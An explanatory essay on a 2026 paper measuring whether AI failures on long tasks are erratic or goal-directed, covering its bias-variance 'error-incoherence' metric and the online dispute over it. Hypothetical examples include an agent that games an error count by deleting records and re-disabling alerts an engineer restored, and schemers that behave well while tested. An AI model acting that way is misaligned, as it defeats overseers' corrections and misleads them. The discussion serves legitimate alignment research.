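# Whether AI failures become more erratic or more goal-directed as tasks get longer

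## The question: purposeful failure or erratic failure

An AI system that fails at a long task may be steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be acting erratically, with no stable goal. Researchers disagree about which kind of failure will be more common as AI systems become more capable and take on longer tasks. The answer matters because some of the best-known arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume that the AI would steadily pursue the wrong goal.

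Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools step by step, seeing each result before taking the next step) the job of moving its customer records from an old database to a new one. The job takes a weekend and several hundred steps. Early on, the agent comes across a progress report that counts error messages, and from then on everything it does lowers that count. It drops any record that might cause an error. It turns off the alerts, and does so again after an engineer turns them back on. By Monday the report shows zero errors, and a third of the customer records are missing. If the company reruns the job from the start, much the same thing happens.

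Now suppose the weekend goes wrong in another way. The agent renames a table, later looks for it under the old name, finds nothing and builds a new one. Two hours later it deletes the original, mistaking it for a duplicate. It changes the date format halfway through, changes it back for some of the records, and spends a while tidying unrelated files. A third of the customer records are lost here too, but a fresh attempt would break something else, or perhaps nothing.

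Both agents do the same amount of damage, but the one with the falling error count works against anyone who tries to correct it, because corrections push the count back up. The agent that deletes its own tables gets in the engineer's way only by accident. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) compares erratic failure to an industrial accident, such as an AI that sets out to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry and causes a meltdown. It also cites a smaller, real case from a 2025 news report, in which a coding tool wiped a software company's database.

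### The step that needs a steady goal

Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher and one of the authors of the 2026 paper, set out the standard catastrophe argument in a blog post of March 2023, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He gives it four steps:

1. People build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans.
2. Further improvement, by people or by the machines themselves, produces machines much more intelligent than any human or human institution.
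3. Those machines are extremely effective at achieving whatever goal their makers programmed or trained them to pursue.
4. If that goal is even slightly out of line with human values, the result is disastrous, because taking power is a useful intermediate step towards almost any goal.

Step 3 assumes more than it seems to. Even a machine that can outthink everyone has to hold to one wrong goal long enough to act on it, through planning, setbacks and chances to do something else. A system that could take over a power grid but drops the project within a day is dangerous, though not in the way the argument describes.

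Other accounts of the argument start from the same assumption. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists as the argument's first premise that any given superhuman system is likely to be "goal-directed", and gives three reasons people believe it. The first is that goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, and the second is that training may produce it unintentionally. The third is that "coherence arguments", which hold roughly that an agent with inconsistent preferences loses out by its own standards, may imply that a somewhat goal-directed system becomes more so over time. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, adds in its wiki that whether the argument succeeds is a quantitative question. That seems right for this premise in particular, because a system can pursue a goal more or less strongly, and for an hour or a year.

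Step 3 assumes what Sohl-Dickstein calls "supercoherence", which is behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or human institution. He argues that most work on misalignment assumes superintelligence will bring supercoherence. His own hypothesis is the opposite: "The more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be."

He had three reasons for suspecting this before he collected any data. First, humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, pursue inconsistent goals and constantly sabotage themselves. Second, when language models did something unexpected, they almost never seemed to be following a clear rival goal, and their behavior depended on small details of wording and on chance. Third, pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very tight constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. The observation about language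 models is now the most dated, since in March 2023 hardly anyone had experience of models working for hours on their own.

Sohl-Dickstein also thinks erratic failure is less likely to come as a surprise. A supercoherent system with a subtly wrong goal may cooperate until that goal conflicts with human interests, whereas an incoherent one would show its incoherence at every stage of development. The last claim is too strong, because a system that fails erratically once in ten thousand attempts could pass many tests first.

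His evidence in 2023 was a small survey of colleagues' judgements. But in a footnote to the post, he restated the hypothesis as a measurable question: when a very capable system does not do what people want, does it reliably do something else, or does it act unpredictably? Three years later, Hägele and colleagues measured this by giving the same model the same task many times and calculating what share of its error came from differences between the attempts. They call this share error-incoherence.

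### Why one prompt gives many outcomes

The measurement only makes sense because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. A model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. The draw depends on a starting number, called the seed, and a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, and raising the temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Hägele and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for the Qwen3 models in their experiments and limited each draw to at most the twenty most probable tokens.

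A single different token can change much of what follows, because the model generates each new token from the text before it, including its own. If one attempt at a physics problem starts from conservation of energy and another from conservation of momentum, the rest of each solution builds on a different start. A run is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or last action. Runs can also differ because the experimenter changes the input slightly, for example by putting different sample questions before the real one.

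Reasoning models extend this process by writing a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, sometimes many thousands of tokens. The number of tokens is the reasoning length. Developers produce these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a scoring procedure rewards the attempts that come out well, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar text. The procedure can reward only what it detects, which gives rise to two of the field's standard worries. Goal misspecification is a gap between the objective that developers train a system on and the one they intended. Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure without doing what the developers wanted it to capture. The agent that brought its error count to zero by throwing away customers did something very similar to reward hacking.

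Developers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes a command, and software executes it and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing the next command. Hägele and colleagues used a simple version of this loop for programming tasks, giving the model only a command line and stopping each run after 250 messages or one hour. Acting through commands makes some mistakes harder to undo. A model can correct an error in its reasoning by writing more text, but if it deletes a database table, every later step starts from a database without that table.

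### The test sets

The 2026 paper relies on four existing collections of tasks, along with an artificial one that its authors built:

- GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form. Its makers call it "Google-proof", meaning that a web search does not easily give the answers away.
- MMLU is also multiple-choice but covers general knowledge across many subjects. Hägele and colleagues took 100 questions from each subject category, 5,700 in all.
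- SWE-bench collects real problems that programmers reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An agent has to repair the code, and unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of behaviour) decide whether the repair works. The experiments use a 500-task subset called SWE-bench Verified.
- The model-written evaluations ask a model about its own dispositions in matters of safety, such as whether it would object to disconnection or accept a change to its training objective. The name misleads slightly here, because Hägele and colleagues chose the portion that humans had written, for its higher quality.

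The multiple-choice and programming tasks all have a target: a correct option, a set of tests to pass, or an answer that counts as safe. Without a target, an experimenter can see that runs differ but can't measure how far they are, on average, from the intended result. The drawback is that the tasks are fairly short and tidy. None resembles working unsupervised on a company's database for a weekend, and the safety questions record a model's answers to a questionnaire, which may not match what it does when it has tools.

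### Four things that people call coherence

Much of the dispute over the 2026 paper is about the word "incoherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paper and its publicity switch between a technical definition of the word and its ordinary meaning. In the comments, one of the paper's authors largely conceded the point about wording. The paper studied what this author would rather call "cross-sample error-consistency", and left out other kinds of coherence that also matter for safety. The authors then revised the text, replacing "incoherence" in the abstract with "error-incoherence".

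At least four different properties go by the name of coherence.

One is having a low error rate. In everyday talk, people who call a model "more coherent" than last year's often mean little more than this.

Consistency across runs means that repeated runs of the same task end in the same outcome. The 2026 paper measures this property, which a system can have without being intelligent. The critical post gives the example of a broken model that returns the same answer to every input, and an author of the paper agreed that such a model counts as extremely coherent by their definition.

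Coherence within a run means that the run's actions serve the same aim from start to finish. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, a forum post by a programmer, describes a familiar way of losing it, in which a coding agent receives a description of a feature, works through many intermediate requirements, and late in the job starts building something that no longer solves the original problem.

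The most theoretical sense is behaviour that fits a single utility function, meaning that the system always chooses what it expects to score highest on a fixed formula for rating outcomes. Sohl-Dickstein's survey question used this sense but also asked how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A commenter on the critical post objected that the two can differ, since an agent can have very convoluted values and still have parts that work well together. Sohl-Dickstein also placed a thermostat in the supercoherent corner of one of his diagrams, and a reader in the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* replied that a thermostat seems to pursue goals only in the narrow setting it suits. The idea is also empty unless the utility function is reasonably simple, because a function that can score every complete history of actions separately can fit any behaviour.

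An example shows that a system can have any one of these properties without the other three. An agent has to sort a folder of a hundred invoices, and it can sort them by date, supplier or amount.

- Few errors only: the agent sorts by date, undoes that to sort by supplier, undoes that to sort by amount, then returns to date, breaking off now and then to correct spelling. Every reshuffle costs effort, and no fixed ranking of the three orders could justify them all. But it nearly always stops with the folder in some acceptable order, a different one from run to run.
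- Consistency across runs only: the agent circles in the same way and never stops. The time limit cuts it off, the software discards the unsaved work, and every run ends with the folder exactly as jumbled as before.
- Coherence within a run only: the agent settles at the outset on an aim unrelated to the request and keeps to it. In one run it makes the folder as small as possible and deletes invoices; in the next it makes the folder as large as possible and copies them. Over many runs its failures look scattered. To the owner of the deleted invoices, that run looked purposeful enough.
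- A single utility function only: the agent maximises a fixed score that gives points for renaming, recolouring and moving invoices, with fewer points for whichever change it has made most. So it hops between them, breaks ties at random and leaves a different mess each time, although every hop was the best move available by its score.

The utility-function case is the weakest, since one could argue that the agent's only aim is a high score, though anyone watching the run would still struggle to say what it was trying to do with the invoices. A commenter on the critical post gave a clearer example of skill without repetition. In many games the best strategy is to choose moves at random in the right proportions, so an excellent player with one fixed objective will play differently every time.

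The invoice job allows several good outcomes, but a multiple-choice question has only one right answer, so a model that makes few errors must also give mostly the same answer from run to run. The open question is whether a model that gets an item wrong keeps choosing the same wrong option or chooses a different one each time.

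## Measuring how much of an AI's error is inconsistent

Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into a part that stays the same each time the model repeats a task and a part that comes from differences between its attempts. Statisticians have long split the errors of numerical predictions this way, and these are the easiest case to follow.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and a model answers 12 in one run and 16 in another. Its squared errors are 4 and 36, which average 20. Its average answer is 14, which misses the target by 4, or 16 when squared. Each single answer lies 2 away from the average answer, or 4 when squared. The parts add up to the whole, 16 + 4 = 20, and they do so for any set of answers, because the deviations above and below an average cancel out:

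error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the average answer to the target. Variance is the average squared distance from the single answers to their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that variance makes up:

error-incoherence = variance / error

In this example, the fraction is 4/20, or 0.2. If the model had answered 14 both times, it would be 0. If the model had answered 6 and 14, it would be 1, because the average is right and all of the error comes from differences between runs.

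For a whole test set, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the questions' variances by the sum of their errors. Questions with larger errors therefore count for more, and a question the model always gets right doesn't count at all. The textbook formula also has a third term, for noise in the target itself, which they set to zero on the assumption that the answer key is correct. If the key is wrong on some question, a model that reliably gives the true answer counts as biased there.

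### One trained model, thirty runs

In textbooks, bias and variance usually describe a way of training. A researcher trains the same kind of model many times, with different data or random seeds, and the variance is how much the resulting models disagree. Hägele and colleagues instead run one trained model many times on the same task.

The change reclassifies some errors from variance to bias. Suppose an accident of training leaves a model with a habit, such as choosing option C whenever a question mentions money, and retraining would have produced a different one. Under the textbook definition, the habit would count as variance because it differs between trained models, but Hägele and colleagues count it as bias because every run of this model shows it. Their definition suits a question about safety, since a company normally deploys many copies of one trained model, and all of them will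 share its quirks.

On the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU, the researchers ran the model 30 times on each question, three times with each of ten different sets of sample questions placed before it. On the programming test SWE-bench and the safety questions, they repeated the same task 30 times. Variance on GPQA therefore includes the model's sensitivity to the sample questions, unlike variance on SWE-bench, so the levels of error-incoherence on the two tests are not comparable.

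To check that 30 runs are enough, the researchers collected 100 runs per question from OpenAI's o3-mini on GPQA and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. The estimates of bias and variance stabilized at around 30 runs. The researchers add that this holds for averages over all the questions but not necessarily for each question, because more runs turn up rarer answers. Those rare answers may be the ones that matter in safety work. If a model does something terrible once in a thousand runs, there is a 97% chance that the behavior won't appear in 30 runs.

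### Answers that are not numbers

Letters can't be averaged, so each multiple-choice answer is written as a list of probabilities, one for each option. A run that answers B puts 1 on B and 0 on the rest. For the commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini), Hägele and colleagues also asked for the probabilities directly, so that an uncertain model could spread probability across the options instead of switching letters between runs. Their main results for these models use the stated probabilities. A model that gives 25% to each of four options in every run has an error-incoherence of 0, as does a model that always picks the same wrong letter, because neither model's answer changes between runs.

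The Brier version treats these lists like the numbers above. A run's error is the squared distance between its list and the correct list, which has 1 for the right option and 0 for every other option. Bias² is the squared distance from the average list to the correct list, and variance is the average squared distance from each run's list to the average list.

The paper's main results use the KL version, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The error of a run is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right option. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign.) The average over runs is a geometric mean, found by multiplying each option's probabilities from all *n* runs, taking the *n*th root, and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. The bias term is the divergence between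 the correct list and this average, and the variance is the mean divergence between this average and each run.

Take a question with two options, of which the first is correct. One run gives the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9).

- Error: −ln 0.9 is 0.105 and −ln 0.1 is 2.303, which average 1.204.
- Average answer: the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.3 for both options, which rescales to (0.5, 0.5).
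- Bias term: −ln 0.5 = 0.693.
- Variance: the divergence between (0.5, 0.5) and either run is 0.511.
- Error-incoherence: 0.511 / 1.204 = 0.42.

The logarithm of zero is infinite, so Hägele and colleagues replaced every zero probability with 10⁻¹². A run that clearly chose a wrong option then has an error of about 27.6, twelve times the error of a run that gave the right option a 10% chance. When they could not extract an answer, which happened with some of the smaller open models, they assigned equal probabilities to all the options. With four options, that gives an error of 1.39, so the KL error for an unreadable answer is about a twentieth of the error for a clear wrong one. They note that the KL and Brier results differ slightly for this reason, though the overall patterns agree.

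The 0/1 version scores a run 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, and uses the most common answer in place of the average. Bias is 0 if that answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, and variance is the chance that a run gives a different answer. A different answer adds an error when the most common answer is right, but can remove one when it is wrong. Suppose a model answers two true-or-false questions. It is right in 90% of runs on the first, so bias is 0, variance is 0.1 and error is 0.1. It is wrong in 90% of runs on the second, so bias is 1, variance is again 0.1 and error is 0.9, which is bias minus variance. Over both questions, bias and variance sum to 1.2, but the error is only 1.0. Variance is therefore not a meaningful share of the error, so Hägele and colleagues report the 0/1 bias and variance separately and compute no ratio.

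For SWE-bench, they record which unit tests each run's code passes. The target is a pass on every test, and the error is the share of tests that fail. Suppose a repair has four tests, and one run fails only the third while another fails only the fourth. SWE-bench normally requires every test to pass, so both runs would count as failures. Measured test by test, the error is 0.25. Bias² and variance each contribute 0.125, so error-incoherence is 0.5. If both runs had failed only the fourth test, error-incoherence would be 0.

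When a run reaches the limit on time or messages, Hägele and colleagues treat the code as unchanged, so tests that passed before still count as passing, and tests that the repair should have fixed still count as failing. An agent that works aimlessly for an hour, does something different in each run and never finishes will therefore get identical test results every time, and all of its error will count as bias.

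The researchers also asked the models the safety questions without answer options. These questions have no target answer, so neither bias nor the ratio can be calculated. Instead, they used an OpenAI text-embedding model to convert each final answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and reported only how widely the lists spread. Two answers that object to disconnection for different reasons may have quite different lists, so a wide spread doesn't necessarily mean that the model kept changing its position.

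### Error-incoherence and the success rate

When a task is scored pass or fail, the ratio reduces to a familiar quantity. This result is not from the paper, but it follows from the squared-error formulas in a few lines. Let *p* be the share of runs that succeed, and score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, with 1 as the target.

- The average outcome is *p*, so bias² is (1 − *p*)².
- Variance is *p*(1 − *p*).
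- The error is their sum, which simplifies to 1 − *p*.
- Error-incoherence is *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*), which is *p*.

On a single pass/fail task, error-incoherence equals the success rate. A model that succeeds in 99 of 100 runs scores 0.99, and a model that succeeds in 1 of 100 scores 0.01, no matter what either model does when it fails.

On a single pass/fail task, the share of variance is one minus the error rate. This contradicts the blog post that accompanies the paper, in which Hägele and colleagues write that the share "disentangles error type and error rate".

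Across many tasks, error-incoherence can distinguish between models with the same overall success rate. Suppose a model has an overall success rate of 90% on ten questions. If it always gets the same nine right and the other one wrong, its error-incoherence is 0. If it gets each of the ten right in 90% of runs, its error-incoherence is 0.9. In general, if you pick one failed run at random from the whole set and try that question again, error-incoherence is the chance that the new attempt succeeds. The paper's remark that resampling can often fix these failures is therefore nearly a restatement of the measure.

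The rule also implies that more mistakes on any one pass/fail question mean a lower ratio. This answers a commenter on the critical LessWrong post, who called it trivially obvious that harder tasks raise the ratio because they bring more mistakes. If the ratio rises on questions that models take longer to answer and get wrong more often, as Hägele and colleagues report, the number of mistakes alone can't be the reason.

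Multiple-choice questions are slightly more complicated than pass/fail outcomes because there are several ways to be wrong. The table gives the error-incoherence of five imaginary models on one question with four options, where each run gives a single letter as its answer. The KL figures depend on using 10⁻¹² in place of zero.

| What the model does over many runs | Brier version | KL version |
|---|---|---|
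| Right in 90% of runs, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Right in 90% of runs, otherwise any of the three wrong options | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Guesses evenly among all four options | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Never right, guesses evenly among the three wrong options | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Always the same wrong option | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model in the top row has a Brier figure of 0.9, which is the share of its error that comes from variance. A wrong letter is a squared distance of 2 from the right one, so with 10% of runs wrong the error is 0.2. The average answer puts 0.9 on the right option and 0.1 on the wrong one, so bias² is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The remaining 0.18 is variance, and 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9. For the model that guesses among all four options, the error is 1.5 and bias² is 0.75, so the ratio is 0.5.

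The model with the fixed mistake scores far higher on incoherence than the guesser, because it is usually right and its failures therefore count as departures from its normal behaviour. Most people would expect the guesser to be the more incoherent of the two, since it has no leaning towards any answer, while the other model makes the same mistake every time it fails. The similarity of that model's failures to each other hardly matters, since spreading them over three wrong options instead of one only raises the ratio from 0.90 to 0.93.

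A more direct measure of whether a model keeps choosing the same wrong option would leave out the successes and calculate how often two failed runs of the same question give the same answer. That rate is 100% for the model with the fixed mistake and one in three for the guesser. Error-incoherence comes closest to this measure when the groups being compared have the same success rate, because any difference must then come from how the errors are distributed.

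### Whether a failing run had a purpose

Even a measure confined to failures would compare only final outcomes. Suppose the agent that moves customer records between databases does the job properly on nine weekends out of ten, and on the tenth pursues a lower error count instead. Its error-incoherence is 0.9. An agent that repeats steps aimlessly and never moves a record scores 0. Neither number shows whether a failing run served one aim throughout, so somebody has to read what the agent did to find out.

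Bias also doesn't imply a wrong goal. A model that misremembers a physical constant will get the same question wrong in every run, but it isn't pursuing anything. In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM distinguishes bias caused by a lack of ability from bias caused by a "propensity", meaning roughly what the system is disposed to aim at. Sohl-Dickstein replied in the comments that he found the distinction confusing, since a lack of ability can itself produce a tendency to behave in a particular way. He is right that both count towards the bias term statistically, but this means the term alone can't show whether an AI is pursuing a wrong goal.

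David Johnston, a commenter whose objections led RobertM to correct part of the post, made a better case for connecting the ratio with purpose. Johnston starts from a worry common among people who expect catastrophe, that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. Such a system would be very good at pursuing the wrong goal. It would have no reason to act at random when it could see the best move, so its failures should be consistent. A system could also draw a new wrong goal at the start of each run and pursue it competently. Johnston thinks this would be unstable, because a system that doesn't keep its goal between runs is liable to lose it from one day to the next as well, and would end up acting without direction.

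The argument gives a reason to treat inconsistent failures as *some* evidence against competent pursuit of a wrong goal, and Johnston claims only that the direction is clear. The argument is weakest where it infers inconsistency within a run from inconsistency between runs. Separate runs share no memory unless someone supplies it, while the text of a single run, or as much of it as fits, remains available to the model as it works. A model could easily settle on different aims in different runs and keep to each one. The argument also requires that failures differ from one another, but a model that is usually right gets a high ratio even when its failures are all the same.

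### The dispute over the name

Much of the criticism would be weaker if the quantity had a more neutral name. One commenter on RobertM's post, who had read only the blog post, compared the work to a habit described in the 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity". A researcher invents something mathematical, names it after a familiar feature of human minds, runs experiments on it, and then claims to have discovered something about that feature. The commenter argued that the researcher first has to show that the mathematical construct and the mental feature are alike in the respects that matter.

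Kinne (2026) makes a similar criticism in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, a commentary for regulators and compliance officers on the website Tech Policy Press. She accepts the mathematics and calls the finding that variance grows on complex tasks valuable. But she argues that it is a "category error" to move from high variance to "incoherence", a conceptual claim that the measurement can't support. She worries that official guidance will cite the conclusion by relying on a peer review that checked only the mathematics.

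Kinne is right about the name. Her claim that the method cannot detect what she calls epistemic drift, in which a model's outputs stay consistent with one another but gradually diverge from reality, is less convincing. If there is a correct answer to compare with, a model that drifts away from it in the same direction in every run will show growing bias, which the decomposition is meant to measure. The method fails when nobody has a correct answer or the answer key is out of date, but so do most other tests. Kinne also has a stake in this as the founder of VeracIQ, a patent-pending method for detecting epistemic drift.

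RobertM criticizes the definition using extreme cases, such as a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Its error-incoherence is at least 0.999, and RobertM asks whether this is supposed to be reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein answered that it would be "a much better position to be in". He argued that if such a model pursued a goal that nobody had trained into it, the goal would vary across copies of the model and over time. He made an exception for a model that its developers had directly trained towards a goal contrary to the user's interests.

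The part about copies is fair within its limits, because copies that each fail in their own way are unlikely to be working together. The part about time doesn't follow, because error-incoherence compares how separate runs end. Sohl-Dickstein pointed to the finding that error-incoherence rises as sequences get longer, but that finding also comes from comparing separate runs.

RobertM's other extreme cases are the broken model that always gives the same answer and a rock, which would supposedly count as extremely coherent too. Sohl-Dickstein said the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies a training objective and a way to compare the rock's output with what the objective calls for. Johnston thought these examples were irrelevant because the paper is about what happens at high levels of capability, and rocks have none. That seems to be a sufficient answer to the rock example,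 but high capability creates another problem, because a success rate near 100% pushes the ratio towards 1 on any single pass/fail task.

Another objection is that a very capable system may have good reason to be unpredictable. The commenter who brought up games in which the best play is random added that a model which always wrote the same story would be useless for creative writing. Sohl-Dickstein partly answers this in his reply to RobertM, where he stresses that the measure concerns errors and not how much successful runs resemble each other, so two different good stories would not count as errors. But suppose two perfect players meet in a fair game without draws. Each wins half the time, and if a win is the target, each has an error-incoherence of 0.5 without having made a mistake. The benchmarks in the paper avoid this problem because random guessing never improves a multiple-choice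 score. It would arise in markets, negotiations or computer security, where an adversary can exploit predictable behavior.

RobertM also complains that the paper leaves no room for deceptive schemers, systems that hide a wrong goal and behave well while people are testing them. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer fits the framework because it consistently brings about an outcome its developers don't want, which is bias. Elsewhere in the comments, RobertM had told Johnston that schemers would look "incoherent" but friendly during the measurement. Both claims can be true, depending on the task. A schemer that acts on its goal in every run of a task will show up as bias on that task. On a test where it sees nothing to gain, it will make only the scattered mistakes of an honest system, and no way of splitting up those mistakes will expose it.

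The author who proposed the narrower label "cross-sample error-consistency" named two kinds of coherence that the paper had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript go together. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper, and admitted that parts were sloppy. He stood by the paper itself and said RobertM's "take on the paper is incorrect".

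The blog post's list of implications has been revised since RobertM quoted the original. The results, first described as "evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents, are now "a piece of evidence". The heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" has become "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent". The statement that alignment priorities shift is now a recommendation to worry "relatively more about reward hacking". A warning that unpredictable AI is still dangerous has been replaced by a caveat that the method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

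The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence" throughout its later results and appendices. But its conclusion still predicts that advanced systems will tend to fail in "inconsistent ways that do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". A comparison of thirty final outcomes can support the claim that failures are inconsistent, but not the claim that no stable goal lies behind them.

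## What happens to errors as reasoning and action sequences lengthen

The longer a model reasons or acts, the larger the share of its error that comes from differences between runs. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. It is also the most relevant to jobs like the weekend database move, which take far longer than any benchmark question. The cause is much less clear, because long runs usually differ from short ones in other ways.

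The researchers did the work in the summer of 2025 with models from the first half of that year: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. They measured reasoning length in tokens, with a limit per answer of 32,000 for Sonnet 4 and 100,000 for the OpenAI models. For the programming tasks, they mainly counted the agent's actions.

For each model, they sorted the questions by the average length of the model's runs, split them into groups of equal size, and calculated one error-incoherence figure for each group.

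### Results on each test

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model. The slope differed between model families, but all sizes of Qwen3 followed almost the same line, even though the larger ones got more questions right. Hägele and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the Qwen3 models' error-incoherence from reasoning length and model size, and length had a much stronger effect. For the commercial models, the trend appeared both when they answered with a single letter and when they gave a probability for each option.

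On SWE-bench, where an agent repairs real code, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions. It started lowest and rose most steeply for o3-mini, and started higher and rose more gently for o4-mini. The pattern was similar when length was measured in output tokens or reasoning tokens. The testing software let Sonnet 4 reason only at its first step, so it took its later actions without a long chain of thought between them, but its errors still became less consistent on tasks that took more actions.

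The safety questions give weaker support. In the multiple-choice version, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on the paper's main example, a set of questions about a model's wish to survive. The researchers left other sets out of their charts if they showed no noticeable trend. They describe the remaining results as varied and sometimes noisy, with rising error-incoherence as the common feature. That shared trend is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had removed the sets without one. The omitted sets also fit poorly with the abstract's claim that the effect holds "across all tasks and frontier models we measure".

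The paper illustrates the finding with Sonnet 4's answers to a question about disconnection, where the model switched between the two options in almost every run. The researchers say they chose this extreme case because its variance was among the highest in the dataset.

When they removed the answer options, they could measure only the variance of the text embeddings, not the bias. The answers varied more on questions that took more reasoning, with few exceptions, and this time the charts cover every set. But a rise in variance alone can't show that variance made up a larger share of the error, or even that the answers were wrong.

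### Harder questions take longer

Models, like people, spend longer on questions they find hard. Accuracy on GPQA fell as reasoning length rose, and different models, including those from different companies, tended to reason at length about the same questions. GPQA's difficulty labels, which come from human experts, were a poor guide to which questions the models found hard. On average, the models reasoned for about the same time in each of the three hardest categories.

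So the groups with the longest reasoning also have the hardest questions, and difficulty alone might explain the trend. Hägele and colleagues accept this and call the result "perhaps unsurprising". They add that the commercial models could have avoided some of the inconsistency by stating their uncertainty as probabilities.

On GPQA, bias and variance both grew with reasoning length in all three versions of the measure, and variance grew faster. The growth in bias contradicts a commenter who called the result trivially obvious and assumed that consistent errors would not become more common just because tasks get harder. The experiment was also needed to find out which of the two would grow faster.

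A little algebra, which again is not from the paper, helps to explain what a rising ratio means. On a single pass/fail task, error-incoherence equals the success rate. For a group of such tasks, let *a* be the average success rate, and let *s* be the average squared distance between each task's success rate and *a*. Then:

error-incoherence = *a* − *s* / (1 − *a*)

Suppose a model repeatedly attempts ten easy tasks, always completing nine of them and never the tenth. Then *a* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.09, so error-incoherence is 0. On each of ten harder tasks, it succeeds half the time, so *a* is 0.5, *s* is 0, and error-incoherence is 0.5. The model is less accurate on the harder tasks, and its errors are less consistent because it sometimes completes the same tasks it fails.

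Multiple-choice questions follow this rule only roughly, but it suggests a simple way to interpret the length result. When a model fails a question that needs little reasoning, the question is more likely to be one it always gets wrong, so another attempt is less likely to succeed than it would be on a question that needs a lot of reasoning.

The formula also limits how far the trend can continue. Since *s* is never negative, error-incoherence on pass/fail tasks can't be higher than the average success rate. If the tasks are so long that the model almost never completes one, error-incoherence will be close to 0 no matter how chaotic the attempts are. With pass/fail scoring, the upward trend therefore has to reverse at some point, so it would be a mistake to extend it from these benchmarks to projects that take a month.

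This may explain part of o3-mini's steep slope on SWE-bench. The model did badly overall, but it fully solved a larger share of the tasks on which it took more actions, and a higher success rate allows a higher ratio.

### Mistakes in the answer key and the time limit

If a model always gets an easy question wrong, the answer key may be at fault. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* flags benchmark questions that may have a wrong key, ambiguous wording or a grading problem, for experts to review. The lab has released the data behind it, covering about a dozen benchmarks, including parts of MMLU.

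Because a wrong key makes a true answer count as bias, wrong keys could produce some of the length trend by themselves, although this is an inference from the definition and nobody seems to have tested it. Imagine 100 questions that need little reasoning, on which a model makes 2 real mistakes per attempt at the whole set, and 100 that need a lot, on which it makes 40. In both groups, variance makes up half of the error. Now add 2 questions with a wrong key to each group, and suppose the model gives the true answer to them every time. Each one adds a full error and no variance:

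| | Questions with short reasoning | Questions with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real mistakes | 2 | 40 |
| Variance among them | 1 | 20 |
| Errors due to a wrong key | 2 | 2 |
| Error-incoherence with correct keys only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Error-incoherence with the wrong keys included | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The ratio is now nearly twice as high in one group as in the other, though the model's real mistakes are equally inconsistent in both. The distortion is large only where real mistakes are rare, so it should matter more for general-knowledge questions than for graduate-level science questions.

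Ambiguous questions could also add to the trend where reasoning is long. A model may reason for a long time about a question with two sensible readings and settle on different readings in different runs. The measure counts this as variance in the model's errors, even though it comes from the question's ambiguity.

Unit tests can be wrong too. If a test rejects correct repairs, every run fails it, and all of that error counts as bias. An agent that has fixed a simple bug will probably stop after a few actions, so faulty tests may add most of their bias to the short tasks, as wrong answer keys do.

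The effect of the limit on SWE-bench runs is harder to judge. A run that reaches the limit counts as having changed nothing, so a task on which every run reaches it adds only bias, which works against the trend. But if half of the runs finish a correct repair just in time and the other half are cut off a few steps before the same repair, the test that the repair should fix has an error-incoherence of 0.5, when without the limit there would be no error. Tasks with many actions are the most likely to have such a mixture, so the limit could create inconsistency among the longest runs even when the agent takes the same approach every time.

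### Comparing runs of the same question

To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs of each GPQA question into those with more reasoning than that question's median and those with less. They did the same on SWE-bench using the number of actions. Each question contributes the same number of runs to both halves, so neither half is harder. A wrong answer key should also add about the same amount of bias to each.

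Average accuracy was similar in the two halves, but on both benchmarks error-incoherence was substantially higher in the half with longer runs. The researchers call this "natural overthinking" because the instructions did not tell the model to think longer in those runs.

The comparison rules out the simplest version of the difficulty objection. It also raises the question of how errors can become less consistent when accuracy stays the same. On pass/fail tasks, there is only one way for this to happen, which two imaginary questions can illustrate:

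| | Success rate in short runs | Success rate in long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 100% | 60% |
| Question 2 | 0% | 40% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.48 |

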